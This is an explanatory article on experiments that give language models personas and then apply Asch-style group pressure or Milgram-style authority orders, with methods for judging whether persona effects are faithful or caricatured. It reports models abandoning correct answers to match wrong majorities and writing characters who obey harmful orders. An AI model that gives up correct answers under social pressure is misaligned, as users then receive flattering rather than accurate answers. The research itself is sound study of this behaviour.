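# How assigned personas change conformity and obedience in language models

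## What happens in an experiment that gives a model a persona and then pressures it?

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of writing to continue whatever text it receives. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that have been trained further to act as helpful assistants. Anyone who sets up such a model can add a persona prompt, which is text describing who the model should be. It usually goes in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's first message. The persona may specify a nationality, gender, age, personality or rank. Without a persona prompt, a chat model shows its default persona, the assistant character its developer trained into it.

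Researchers have combined persona prompts with two kinds of social pressure, using designs based on two American experiments of the 1950s and 1960s. The first tests conformity, which means moving one's answer toward a group's whether or not the group is right. The model is told that several other participants all chose the same wrong answer. The second tests obedience, and in it an authority orders the model to do something, usually something harmful. Researchers then compare the yielding rate, the share of trials in which the model gives in, across personas. Some hope to use models as stand-ins for human subjects, while others want to know whether AI agents with assigned roles will adopt one another's mistakes.

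### Asch's lines and Milgram's shocks

The psychologist Solomon Asch seated seven to nine male college students in a classroom and showed them two cards. One card had a single line. The other had three lines, one the same length as the first card's line and two that differed from it by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The students named the matching line aloud, in the order of their seats. Only one student was a real subject. The others were working for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer first.

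People who judge such lines alone make mistakes less than 1 percent of the time. Asch's *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955) reported that 123 subjects facing a unanimous majority gave its wrong answer in 36.8 percent of their judgments. About a quarter of the subjects never yielded and a few yielded nearly every time, so the figure is not the share of people who conformed. Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment* summarizes an earlier series with 50 students, in which the rate was 32 percent. Both rates are usually rounded to "about a third."

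Asch then varied the group's size and unanimity. A single opponent had almost no effect. Subjects erred 13.6 percent of the time with two opponents and 31.8 percent with three, and adding more made little difference. Having one other person give the correct answers mattered far more, reducing subjects' errors to a quarter. If that ally joined the majority after six trials, errors rose again to about the level seen with a unanimous group. Asch also tried to make the majority so plainly wrong that nobody would follow it, but some subjects still yielded when the lines differed by seven inches.

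In interviews afterward, some subjects said they had concluded that the majority must be right, and some said they had gone along while suspecting it was wrong. Psychologists now distinguish informational influence, in which a person takes other people's answers as evidence, from normative influence, in which a person goes along to avoid standing out. The one-third conformity rate is not universal. In a 1980 British replication, which Simply Psychology also describes, students of engineering, mathematics and chemistry joined the wrong majority in one trial out of 396.

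In obedience experiments, the pressure comes from one person in charge instead of a group of equals, as in Asch's experiments. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, Milgram (1963) recruited 40 men between 20 and 50 for what they believed was a study of memory at Yale University. A rigged draw made each of them the "teacher". The "learner", an accountant whom Milgram had trained for the part, sat in the next room with his arms strapped down. For every wrong answer, the teacher had to press the next of 30 switches on a shock generator. The switches went from 15 to 450 volts and were labeled from "Slight Shock" to "Danger: Severe Shock" and finally "XXX". The learner received no shocks, but at 300 volts he pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again after 315 volts, and the teacher heard nothing from him after that.

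The experimenter told the teacher to count silence as a wrong answer. Whenever the teacher balked, the experimenter used up to four prods in order, starting with "Please continue" and ending with "You have no other choice, you must go on." If the teacher still refused after the fourth prod, the session ended. Of the 40 teachers, 26 reached the last switch, many of them sweating, trembling or stuttering. The other 14 stopped between 300 and 375 volts. Yale psychology students who read a description of the procedure had guessed, on average, that 1.2 percent of people would reach the last switch.

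### The same pressure as text

A language model cannot sit in a row of chairs, so the experimenter writes the situation down. Here is an invented prompt in the manner of Asch, with a persona in its first sentence:

> You are Teresa, a 52-year-old bus driver from Porto. You are taking part in a study of judgment with seven other people. The standard line is 20 cm long. Line A is 15 cm long, line B is 20 cm long and line C is 26 cm long. Which line is as long as the standard? Participant 1 answered C. Participant 2 answered C. Participant 3 answered C. Participant 4 answered C. Participant 5 answered C. Participant 6 answered C. Participant 7 answered C. Reply with one letter.

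The correct answer is B, and a reply of C counts as yielding. Seven short sentences, which the experimenter wrote in advance, replace Asch's confederates. The experimenter tests the persona's effect by rerunning the prompt with the opening persona sentence changed or removed, and tests the peers' effect by deleting their answers.

That last comparison needs more care with a model than it did with Asch's students, because a model's answers vary between runs and the answer to a written question may be less obvious than the length of a line on a card. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) asked six current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without personas, to choose the missing word in a sentence. Each model answered every question 100 times alone and another 100 times after reading that 1, 2, 5 or 10 other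 participants had all picked a word that the model chose less often when alone. Each trial was a new chat, so nothing carried over. They measured the conformity shift, Δₙ = sₙ − s₀, where sₙ is the share of trials in which the model picks the group's word when n others have picked it, and s₀ is the share when it answers alone.

With ten participants, the shift averaged 49 percentage points when the group's word was one the model often produced unprompted, 30 points when it was a close synonym the model had never produced, and zero when it had a very different meaning. Some of Asch's subjects, by contrast, went along with the group even when its answer was off by seven inches. If a persona experiment uses a question on which the model never yields, a persona that makes the model more independent can't lower its conformity, and the experimenter could easily conclude that the persona has no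 effect.

Milgram's procedure becomes a story that the experimenter feeds to the model one step at a time. One invented step might read:

> Ms. Duarte has pressed the 300-volt switch. The learner pounds on the wall and gives no answer. Ms. Duarte asks whether she should stop. The experimenter tells her to continue. Ms. Duarte

The text ends after the name, so the model has to write what she does next. Other experimenters address the model directly, tell it that it *is* Ms. Duarte, and have it choose whether to continue or stop. The two tests differ slightly because in the first the model is writing about somebody, and it may write a cruel act for a character that it would refuse to carry out under its own default persona. Experimenters can also change who gives the order. *CoBRA* (2025), a method for setting the strength of biases in simulated people, turns Milgram's paradigm into written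 scenarios with three types of authority, including an individual human expert.

### An early simulation of Milgram

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, ran a story of this kind through all 30 switches. They wanted to simulate a whole sample of participants and see whether it behaved like Milgram's. Each persona was only a title and a surname. The researchers took the ten most common surnames in each of five racial groups from United States census data and paired each with "Mr." and "Ms.", which made 100 simulated people.

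Each run began with a fixed introduction that described Yale, the payment, the straps and the panel, followed by a short practice round in which the subject gave the learner two shocks. Then, level by level:

1. The program added a sentence or two with the current voltage and what the learner did.
2. It added the subject's name, and the model continued from there. The program kept only the first sentence.
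3. The same model then judged that sentence twice, in the role of the experimenter: did the subject stop the experiment, and did the subject deliver the shock?
4. If the subject had stopped, the run ended. If the subject had merely failed to give the shock, the program added the next of Milgram's four prods and repeated the level. A subject who still disobeyed after all four ended the run too.

The question about stopping was added late. In a pilot, the model kept writing that the subject had ended the experiment, once by pressing a red stop button that was not in the prompt.

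When text-davinci-002, a GPT-3 model long since superseded, simulated 100 subjects in Milgram's obedience experiment, 75 went to 450 volts, compared with 26 of 40 (65 percent) in Milgram's laboratory. The stopping points also look similar to those of human subjects. Of the 25 simulated subjects who quit, 18 did so at 300 volts, where the learner begins to protest.

The resemblance is weaker than those totals suggest. Only two of the 25 early endings came after the subject had exhausted the four prods. The other 23 ended because the model classified a sentence as stopping, and those sentences include ones in which the subject calls for the experimenter or checks with him. Milgram's experimenter would have told such a person to go on, so under the original rules the simulated rate might well have been higher than 75%. The practice round also contains a stock sentence in which the subject shocks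 the learner and moves on to the next question. In the published record of one subject, "Mr. Lopez", the model repeats that sentence almost word for word at nearly every wrong answer up to 300 volts, so some of this obedience may just be the model continuing a pattern from the practice round.

Aher and colleagues also worried that the model had almost certainly read about Milgram's experiment, so they invented a second one. In it, the subject must keep a drowsy driver alert and, after each stretch of dangerous driving, presses a button that briefly submerges the driver's chamber in water. Again, 75 of 100 subjects continued to the end. Aher and colleagues conceded that the new story has the same basic structure as Milgram's, so a model familiar with his experiment could still have recognized it.

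The paper reports the Milgram results for all 100 subjects together, not by title or surname. It therefore doesn't show whether "Ms." subjects stopped sooner than "Mr." subjects, or whether subjects with names from one racial group continued longer than those with names from another. The researchers could have made these comparisons, since they split the results by title in another experiment with the same model, the Ultimatum Game. In that game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Simulated men accepted an offer of $2 from a woman about 60 percent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20 percent of the time. A title alone could evidently change this model's behavior substantially. In the shock experiment, though, the researchers used names to vary the subjects and did not measure how the persona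 affected obedience.

### Forms of persona

Later experimenters have made the persona the thing they vary. It can take several forms, and the examples below are invented.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare label | You are Japanese. |
| Trait adjectives | You are trusting, gentle and quick to forgive. |
| Rank | You are a trainee. The other participants are department heads. |
| Survey profile | You are a woman of 61 in rural Ohio. You left school at 18, attend church weekly and earn under $40,000 a year. |
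| Life story | I grew up over my parents' shop, and when my father fell ill I took over the books... |

When a persona is only a label, such as "Japanese", the model has to infer almost entirely from its training what that implies about disagreeing with a group. Trait adjectives leave less to infer and can nearly dictate the answer. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) put one sentence about personality at the start of the system prompt and then had five scripted confederates answer before the model. The agreeable persona was "warm, cooperative, and values group harmony highly", and the disagreeable one was skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing with others, so both descriptions already suggested whether to go along with a unanimous group.

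A survey profile copies a real respondent's answers about age, schooling, income and so on, so a researcher can build a simulated sample with the same make-up as a human one. A persona can also be a fuller life story. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, argues that many simulations fail because researchers tell an assistant to play a person. Kang instead uses base models, which have not had the training that turns a model into an assistant. Given an open prompt such as "Tell me about yourself", a base model writes a first-person biography, which becomes the persona.

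Nobody chose the narrator's traits, such as age and income, in advance, so Kang estimates them and then pairs each story with a real survey respondent. Kang scores each possible pairing by multiplying the probabilities that the narrator shares each of the respondent's traits. For example, if the narrator has a 0.9 chance of being in the respondent's age group, a 0.8 chance of having the same schooling and a 0.5 chance of having the same income, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. Each respondent gets the story with the highest score, though a stricter version uses each story only once and maximizes the total score. On opinion surveys by the Pew Research Center, these personas came closer to the human distribution of answers than earlier methods did.

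### Personality traits and moderators

Most personality personas draw on the Big Five, the personality model psychologists use most widely. It gives each person a score, usually from a questionnaire, on each of five scales: openness to new ideas and experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and distress). Agreeableness, the trait of being warm, cooperative and trusting, is the one we would most expect to affect conformity.

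A moderator is a characteristic that changes how strongly social pressure works. Asch ends his article by asking about possible moderators, including whether independence is related to character, whether it depends on cultural conditions, and whether leaders are more independent than other people. Asch's students and Milgram's 40 participants were all men, so neither study could have shown a difference between the sexes.

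To test whether a persona trait moderates the effect of pressure, an experiment has to run each persona both alone and under pressure, then compare how much each persona's error rate rises. Suppose an agreeable persona picks the wrong line in 30 percent of trials under pressure and a disagreeable one in 20 percent. If both are always right when alone, pressure added 30 points for the first and 20 for the second, so agreeableness strengthened its effect by 10 points. But suppose the agreeable persona also makes the model careless, so that it picks the same wrong line in 10 percent of trials alone. Then pressure added 20 points for each persona, and agreeableness did not moderate its effect. Checking whether an effect in the right direction is also realistic in size requires human data on the same comparison.

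### Labels on the peers

Besides giving the tested model a persona, an experimenter can describe the other participants, which also changes how often the model yields. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on nine tasks, including a written version of Asch's line-judgment task. Seven scripted peers gave the same wrong answer. When no participant was labeled, the models switched from their own answer to the group's in 13.3 percent of trials.

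In one version, a sentence in the system prompt placed the model in Group Blue without explaining what the group was, and each peer's answer had a group label. The models gave in to peers from Group Blue in 16.4 percent of trials and to peers from Group Green in 4.2 percent. The sentence about the model was the same in both cases, so only the peers' labels can account for the gap.

Asch's subjects conformed less when they had an ally, but group labels also removed this benefit for the models. Averaged over three ways of dividing the groups, models yielded to a majority from their own group in 16.7 percent of trials. The rate was almost the same, 16.4 percent, when one member of that group dissented and gave the correct answer, and it rose to 21.4 percent when the correct dissenter came from the other group. When Soffer and colleagues had the models reason step by step before answering, the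 models yielded to unlabeled peers half as often, and most of the effects of group membership disappeared.

Some persona prompts describe both the model and its peers. "You are a trainee and the others are department heads" gives the model a low rank and its peers a high one, so if yielding goes up, either could be the cause. National personas have a similar but less obvious problem. With "You are Japanese", the model isn't told who the other seven people are, and it may treat them as compatriots or as foreigners. To isolate the persona's effect, an experimenter has to state who the peers are and keep that description the same while changing the persona.

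## How can a faithful moderator effect be told from a caricature?

Suppose an experimenter changes only the persona and finds that one persona joins a wrong majority of peers more often than another. The difference may faithfully reproduce a moderator effect found in people. It may also be a caricature, meaning that it is larger, more uniform or more stereotyped than the human difference. Or one persona may simply make more mistakes, even without peers.

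### Subtracting the errors a persona makes alone

Let P be the share of trials in which a persona gives the group's wrong answer under pressure, and E the share in which it gives that same answer alone. The moderator effect M is then a difference of differences between personas A and B:

M = (P_A − E_A) − (P_B − E_B)

Each bracket is the conformity shift that Rajasekaran and Vasileiou measured for models without personas. Here is an invented example in which each persona answers 200 questions alone and 200 questions after seven scripted peers:

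| Persona | Group's wrong answer under pressure | Same answer alone | Added by pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80-year-old | 34% | 16% | 18 points |
| 30-year-old | 22% | 4% | 18 points |

The raw gap is 12 points, but M is zero. The model may simply write an 80-year-old as forgetful.

M is also noisy because it combines four separate percentages. If the trials are independent, 200 questions per cell give it a 95 percent margin of error of about 10 points either way, and reducing that to 5 points would take nearly 900 questions per cell. An effect of two or three points may also depend on the choice of scale. Among the trials in which each persona would have avoided the wrong answer when answering alone, pressure converted 21 percent for the older persona (18 of 84) and 19 percent for the younger (18 of 96).

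Short demographic labels may not much change how many errors a model makes when it answers alone. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) gave four models personas such as "You are a female" or "You are a migrant" and tested them on exam questions in 18 subjects. Of 720 comparisons between personas, five showed a significant difference in accuracy, and two remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Each comparison used only 100 questions, so it could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. The study didn't include personas defined by personality or rank, so an experimenter who uses those still has to measure E.

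### When a changed answer is not conformity

Many experiments ask the model a question, show it what the peers chose, and ask again. Models sometimes change their answers even when nobody has disagreed with them, so a changed answer is not necessarily conformity.

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They had five copies of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, answer multiple-choice exam questions separately, and kept 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. Each copy then reconsidered its first answer to each question in three separate calls. It saw nothing from the other copies in one call, their answers in another, and both their answers and their reasoning in the third.

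The copies changed 37.0 percent of their 5,200 answers when they reconsidered alone and 46.9 percent after seeing their peers' answers. An experimenter who ran only the version with peers might have reported a conformity rate of nearly 47 percent. Hao and colleagues counted a change as strict conformity only if the copy kept its answer when it reconsidered alone and switched to a peer's answer when it saw the peers. Of the 3,277 answers that were stable alone, 960 (29.3 percent) met this definition. Of those 960 switches, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right, and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

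How often a model changes its answers without peers depends heavily on the model. On the same set of exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 percent of its answers without peers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 percent. When shown its peers' answers, Qwen3-Plus changed only 47.8 percent. Subtracting the rate without peers from the rate with peers would give it a conformity of minus 26 points, even though 169 of its stable answers moved to a peer's answer. The rate also depends on how the request is worded. In a separate test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8 percent of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7 percent when asked to reconsider.

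The baseline E therefore has to come from a prompt that matches the pressure prompt except for the peers. If the peers' answers appear before the model first answers, one fresh question without them is enough. If the model answers first and then sees the peers' answers, the baseline also needs a second request for an answer, worded as it is in the pressure prompt.

A fair comparison of two personas' strict rates uses only questions on which both personas were stable. A persona that often wavers alone has only its firmest answers in the stable group, which makes it look more independent than it is. Some of the 960 switches may still be chance, because a single steady answer doesn't prove that the model would have been steady a second time.

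### Saturation

The difference of differences is misleading under saturation, when a persona fixes the outcome near 0 or 100 percent and leaves the pressure little room to change it. In an invented example based on Milgram's shock story, a persona described as cruel goes to 450 volts in 99 percent of runs when the experimenter orders it to continue, and in 97 percent when the experimenter leaves it free to stop. An ordinary persona does so in 65 percent of runs with orders and 5 percent without. Orders add 2 points for the cruel persona and 60 for the ordinary one, so M is −58, as if cruelty made people far less responsive to authority. But orders could have added at most 3 points to the cruel persona's rate, so this experiment could not have shown that the cruel persona was responsive.

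Saturation can also hide a difference between personas. If two personas both yield to seven peers in every trial, the measured gap is zero, even if one would have yielded to two peers and the other would have needed at least five. To avoid this, an experimenter can soften the persona's description, choose questions on which the model is less certain, or increase the majority one peer at a time.

A measure of caricature can also saturate. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) defined a caricature as text that a reader could tell from what the model writes for an unspecified person (individuation) and that exaggerates the features that set the persona apart. They measured individuation by training a classifier to separate the persona's text from the unspecified person's. When GPT-4 answered interview questions, the classifier's average accuracy was above 95 percent for every persona,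 so individuation could not show which personas were more caricatured.

They therefore relied on an exaggeration score, which is 0 when the text resembles an unspecified person's answer on the topic and 1 when it resembles what the persona writes with no topic. In simulated forum posts, nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas had the highest scores. For example, a nonbinary persona asked to comment on computers and electronics wrote mainly about identity. Broad topics such as health produced more exaggeration than specific ones. However, both scores compare GPT-4's text only with other GPT-4 text, so showing that a difference is larger than it is among humans requires human data.

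### Five checks

Once an experimenter has an M that saturation hasn't distorted, five comparisons help to show whether it is faithful.

| Check | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The sign of M in the model and in people | The model shows differences where people show none |
| Size | M in the model and M in people | The model's effect is several times larger |
| Spread | Variation among individuals who share the trait | Nearly everyone in the group responds alike |
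| Situation | Yielding with and without an ally | The persona yields, or refuses, regardless |
| Wording | M under several descriptions of the same persona | The effect disappears or reverses |

### Direction and size

A persona effect that runs in the same direction as the human effect is weak evidence by itself. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, repeated 156 published psychology and management experiments with language models. The models matched the direction and significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects, according to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026), but they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that had not been significant in people. A model that produces a difference almost everywhere will often match people where they do differ. The comparison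 is much more informative if it includes traits that make no difference to human conformity.

Models reproduce moderator effects less reliably than main effects. A moderator effect is a statistical interaction, such as pressure raising errors more for one group than for another, while a main effect is that pressure raises errors at all. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) reports that models in the work of Cui and colleagues reproduced 46 to 63 percent of interactions, against 73 to 81 percent of main effects. In *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas* (2024), a replication of media experiments, personas run on Claude 3.5 reproduced 84 of 111 main effects but only 6 of 22 interactions. Interactions often fail to replicate with human subjects too, because they need larger samples, so some of those 22 may have been false to begin with.

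The clearest recent evidence on size comes from opinion surveys. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude models and two Llama models the demographic profiles of real respondents to an American survey and a survey of 63 countries. For each question they calculated η² (eta-squared), the share of all variation in the answers that lies between groups:

η² = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

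Political views explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 percent in the models' answers. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10 percent in people and 60 to 69 percent in the models. These are extreme cases. The median excess over the human share was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and prompt, excluding one setup in which the smallest model mostly gave unusable replies. The gaps between groups were two to four times as large as in people, and the models put the wrong group at the top in 50 to 72 percent of cases. The larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

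*SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human behavior, includes questions chosen because demographic groups differ widely in their answers. On these questions, models simulated particular groups less accurately than they simulated the general population.

Large demographic effects are possible in people, but they are not typical. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, examined ten datasets in which people had rated texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The raters' recorded characteristics, such as age, gender and sometimes attitudes, explained at most 10.6 percent of the variation in ratings. Similar information explained 72 percent of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012. Hu and Collier recommend using regression to measure how much such characteristics explain in human data before running simulations.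 For conformity, this would show how large a persona's effect ought to be.

### Spread within the group

A high η², the share of variation in answers explained by group membership, can mean that a model exaggerates the differences between groups, flattens the differences within them, or both. Consider two equally large groups of people whose average answers differ by a quarter of the within-group standard deviation. Group membership explains about 1.5 percent of the variation in their answers. If a model quadruples the gap between the averages without changing the spread within each group, the share rises to 20 percent. If it keeps the gap and cuts the spread to about a third, the share rises to 11 percent. If it does both, the share rises to 67 percent.

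Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested the flattening directly in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They collected written answers from 3,200 people covering 16 identities and compared them with 100 answers per persona and question from each of four models. The models' answers were less varied for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. When sorted onto a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three points. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not solve this. GPT-4 became incoherent before its answers were as varied in meaning as people's.

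The models in that study date from 2023, but the problem persists. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a large study of "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular people, in which the twins varied less than the people on 154 of 164 outcomes. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a game where players on a network repeatedly choose whether to cooperate with their neighbors. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 percent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation between players of 17 points. Agents run on Llama 4 cooperated in 29 percent, with a standard deviation of 7. But on a network where some players had many more neighbors than others, the standard deviations were close, at 15 points for the agents and 16 for people.

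If every simulated subject yields in 37 percent of trials, the average matches Asch's, but the group lacks his mix of people who never yielded and others who nearly always did. Rerunning one persona prompt 100 times can't show whether a model reproduces this variation, because the reruns measure the model's randomness, not differences between people. The experimenter needs many different simulated individuals who share the trait, built from survey profiles or life stories, for example, and enough trials with each to estimate its yielding rate.

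Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups they did not belong to. For some identities, the models' answers resembled these outsiders' imitations more than the answers of actual members. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The resemblance to outsiders' imitations was stronger when prompts used labels such as "Black woman" than when they used names. In a conformity experiment, a persona could likewise yield as often as outsiders expect the group to, rather than as often as its members do. Giving the test to one human sample and asking another to guess how the group would respond would help to distinguish these cases.

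### Changing the situation

Asch's subjects conformed much less when they had an ally, so a persona that simulates a conforming person should also conform less when it has an ally. If it conforms just as often, the model may be treating "conforming" as an instruction to agree.

Models without personas can respond to allies. In the GPT-4o experiment, Hao and colleagues looked at copies that had started with the right answer and kept it when reconsidering alone. When none of the four peers agreed with them, 68.4 percent adopted a peer's wrong answer. With one peer on their side, 41.6 percent did, and with three, 6.3 percent. One ally reduced conformity less than in Asch's experiments, and part of the reduction may come from the questions, since peers are more likely to agree with a correct copy on easier ones. An ally doesn't always help. In the experiments by Soffer and colleagues, a dissenter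 from the model's own group made almost no difference. To use the ally check on a persona, an experimenter therefore has to run the same ally condition both on the model without the persona and on human subjects.

Changing the situation in other ways can expose a mismatch that averages hide. In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed simulated people on a topic and on how open they were to persuasion, then paired them for a conversation. Another model rated their final agreement from 1 to 5. In the model they examined most closely, Gemma 3 12B, more open pairs agreed more, as expected. But among pairs with the most opposed views, the least open pairs agreed the most. Telling both partners to hold a firm stance raised agreement in opposed pairs by 0.2 points, when it should have lowered it. On each of the four more demanding tests, at most one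 of the nine open-weight models passed.

### Rewording the persona

If an effect comes from a trait, it should persist when the prompt expresses that trait differently. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) crossed three ways of assigning a role with three ways of indicating race and gender. A prompt could address the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), ask it to think of such a person, or present the details as an interview. It could use plain descriptors, form-like categories, or only a title and surname. In five open-weight models, the interview format and the surnames produced less stereotyped self-descriptions and brought survey answers closer to those of real Americans.

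The way a prompt signals a demographic group can affect a model's answers more than the group itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, including GPT-5.2, on health, salary and legal advice for users whose race was signaled by a name, a dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement. It measured how each signal shifted the model's answer to each question, then correlated those shifts. The pattern of shifts was almost the same for Black and White users when their race was signaled in the same way (a correlation of 0.98), but less similar when the same race was signaled in different ways (0.66). In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals favored Black users and others favored White users. The prompts described the user, not the model's persona, so this is indirect evidence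 for persona experiments, but it is a good reason not to rely on a single label.

The wording of the task can also change conformity. When Hao and colleagues rephrased their debate prompt without changing its meaning, strict conformity on the science questions fell from 29.2 to 25.6 percent. Such a shift cancels out of M if it is the same for both personas, but an experimenter can't assume it is. It is safer to repeat the whole comparison, with and without peers, under each wording and report the range of M.

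## Do national personas conform as collectivism would predict?

Nationality is a good test of whether personas reproduce real differences, because psychologists have repeated Asch's experiment in many countries and found more conformity in some than in others. The usual explanation is collectivism. When personal and shared goals conflict, people in collectivist cultures generally think it right to put the goals they share with their family, work group or nation first, while people in individualist cultures find it acceptable to put their own first. Someone who values harmony with the group should be more willing to go along with a wrong majority.

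Power distance, a different cultural measure from collectivism, is the extent to which the less powerful members of a society accept and expect power to be distributed unequally. It should therefore matter more for obeying a superior than for agreeing with equals. Researchers usually take both measures from Geert Hofstede, who calculated country scores from attitude surveys of one multinational company's employees between 1967 and 1973. On his individualism scale, the United States scores 91, Japan 46 and South Korea 18.

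### Asch's experiment in 17 countries

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments with a total of 4,627 participants. All used Asch's line-judgment task, with a unanimous majority in the room or in neighboring booths. On average, participants gave the majority's wrong answer in 29 percent of critical trials, and the averages of individual experiments ranged from 0 to 60 percent.

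For each experiment, Bond and Smith calculated an effect size by subtracting the errors people made alone from the errors they made under pressure, then dividing by the standard deviation among the people under pressure. They used regression to estimate how this effect varied with a country's individualism, holding constant factors such as the size of the majority, the share of women and the date. The effect was 0.007 standard deviations smaller for each additional point of individualism. Japan scores 45 points lower than the United States, so the regression predicts an effect about 0.3 standard deviations larger in Japan. The average effect of 1.06 standard deviations corresponded to an average error rate of 29 percent, so people in Japan would be expected to yield very roughly 9 percentage points more often.

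Collectivism also predicted conformity when Bond and Smith replaced Hofstede's scores with those from two other surveys of values. Power distance was not significantly related to conformity. Across the American experiments, conformity fell by about 0.008 standard deviations a year, or 0.3 over four decades. By these estimates, Americans of the early 1950s and early 1990s differed in conformity about as much as Americans and Japanese people do.

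These averages come from a very uneven sample, in which the United States supplied 97 of the experiments and ten of the 17 countries supplied one each. Individualism and the other features together explained only about 18 percent of the variation between experiments. Bond and Smith also had to assume that the participants, who were mostly students, shared their country's average values.

The Japanese results show that a country's score can be a poor predictor of what happens in a particular experiment. In one experiment, Japanese students conformed less than Americans had, and some seemed to move away from the majority's answer. In another, they conformed much more when the majority were their friends than when they were strangers. Collectivism may therefore make people more responsive to their own group but not to strangers. Bond and Smith also question whether "conformity" is the right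 word everywhere, because in some cultures people consider it tactful to agree in public while privately disagreeing.

### Milgram's experiment across countries

Milgram originally wanted to know whether Germans were more obedient than other people, and he ran his experiments at Yale to establish an American baseline. Later replications found no clear national pattern. According to Behavioral Scientist's *How Would People Behave in Milgram’s Experiment Today?*, the average obedience rate was 60.94 percent in American studies and 65.94 percent in foreign ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Rates ranged from 31 to 91 percent in the United States and from 28 to 87.5 percent elsewhere.

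A textbook page from Maricopa Community Colleges gives some of the national obedience rates from a review by the psychologist Thomas Blass: 42 percent in India, about 50 percent in Spain and about 80 percent in Germany and Austria. India is more collectivist than Austria and has far higher power distance by Hofstede's scores, so if either trait made people more obedient, we would expect India to have the higher rate. Its rate was lower, but the studies used different procedures, so these figures don't establish that either trait makes people less obedient.

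Blass (1999), in *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years*, found that the lowest obedience rate in a standard version of Milgram's experiment, 28 percent, came from Australia and the highest, 91 percent, from the United States. Both countries are near the top of Hofstede's individualism scale. Blass also found no trend over time, with a rank correlation of 0.002 between year of publication and obedience rate for studies published from 1963 to 1985.

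Faithful national personas should therefore conform somewhat more as collectivism rises, but their obedience should show no clear relationship with it. A model that simply writes people from collectivist countries as deferential might reproduce the pattern for conformity, but it would also wrongly make them more obedient.

### Five agents with nationalities

In an early experiment, *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) gave national personas to copies of GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model now long out of date, and let the copies influence one another. They took questions about international issues from surveys conducted in many countries and told each copy to answer as a person of a particular nationality, so the cue described the model itself.

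Baltaji and colleagues first had each agent answer a question privately. They removed agents whose answers did not fit the survey results for their assigned country, then put the rest in groups of five. Each group discussed the question while a chat manager chose who spoke next and summarized the group's final answer. Each agent then answered privately again. The researchers told the agents to collaborate in one version, and to debate and defend their opinions in the other.

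These are the results from the debates:

| How the five agents' first answers divided | Agents | Changed their private answer | Share of those changes that went to the group's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed | Everyone | 14.5% | 60% |
| Four against one | The lone dissenter | 46.0% | 88% |
| Four against one | The majority | 31.3% | 68% |
| Three against two | The minority pair | 43.5% | 79% |
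| Three, one and one | Each single dissenter | 54.6% | 76% |

Lone dissenters changed their answers more often than the agents who outnumbered them, and nearly always to the group's final answer. But pressure probably didn't cause all of these changes, since 14.5 percent of agents changed their answer even when everyone had started out agreeing. We can't tell how many it did cause because the experiment, unlike Hao and colleagues', had no condition in which agents reconsidered alone.

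Having an ally hardly helped agents resist the majority, unlike in Asch's experiment. An agent in a minority of two changed its answer almost as often as a lone dissenter, even though it also faced one fewer opponent. Also unlike people, agents changed their answers most in groups that began with many different opinions. This may be because these groups formed on questions the model was already unsure about.

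The nationalities of the other participants could be enough to change what an agent said. When an agent with a minority opinion spoke first, it often expressed a different opinion from its private one, even though it had seen only who the others were. The model may have guessed their opinions from their countries, but the experiment cannot confirm this.

Some agents also slipped into another nationality. Baltaji and colleagues searched the transcripts for phrases such as "As an X agent" in which X was the wrong country. They found such phrases in about one in 200 messages when agents collaborated, and about one in 5,500 when agents debated under instructions to stand firm and keep their personas. This search would miss an agent that took on another country's outlook without announcing it.

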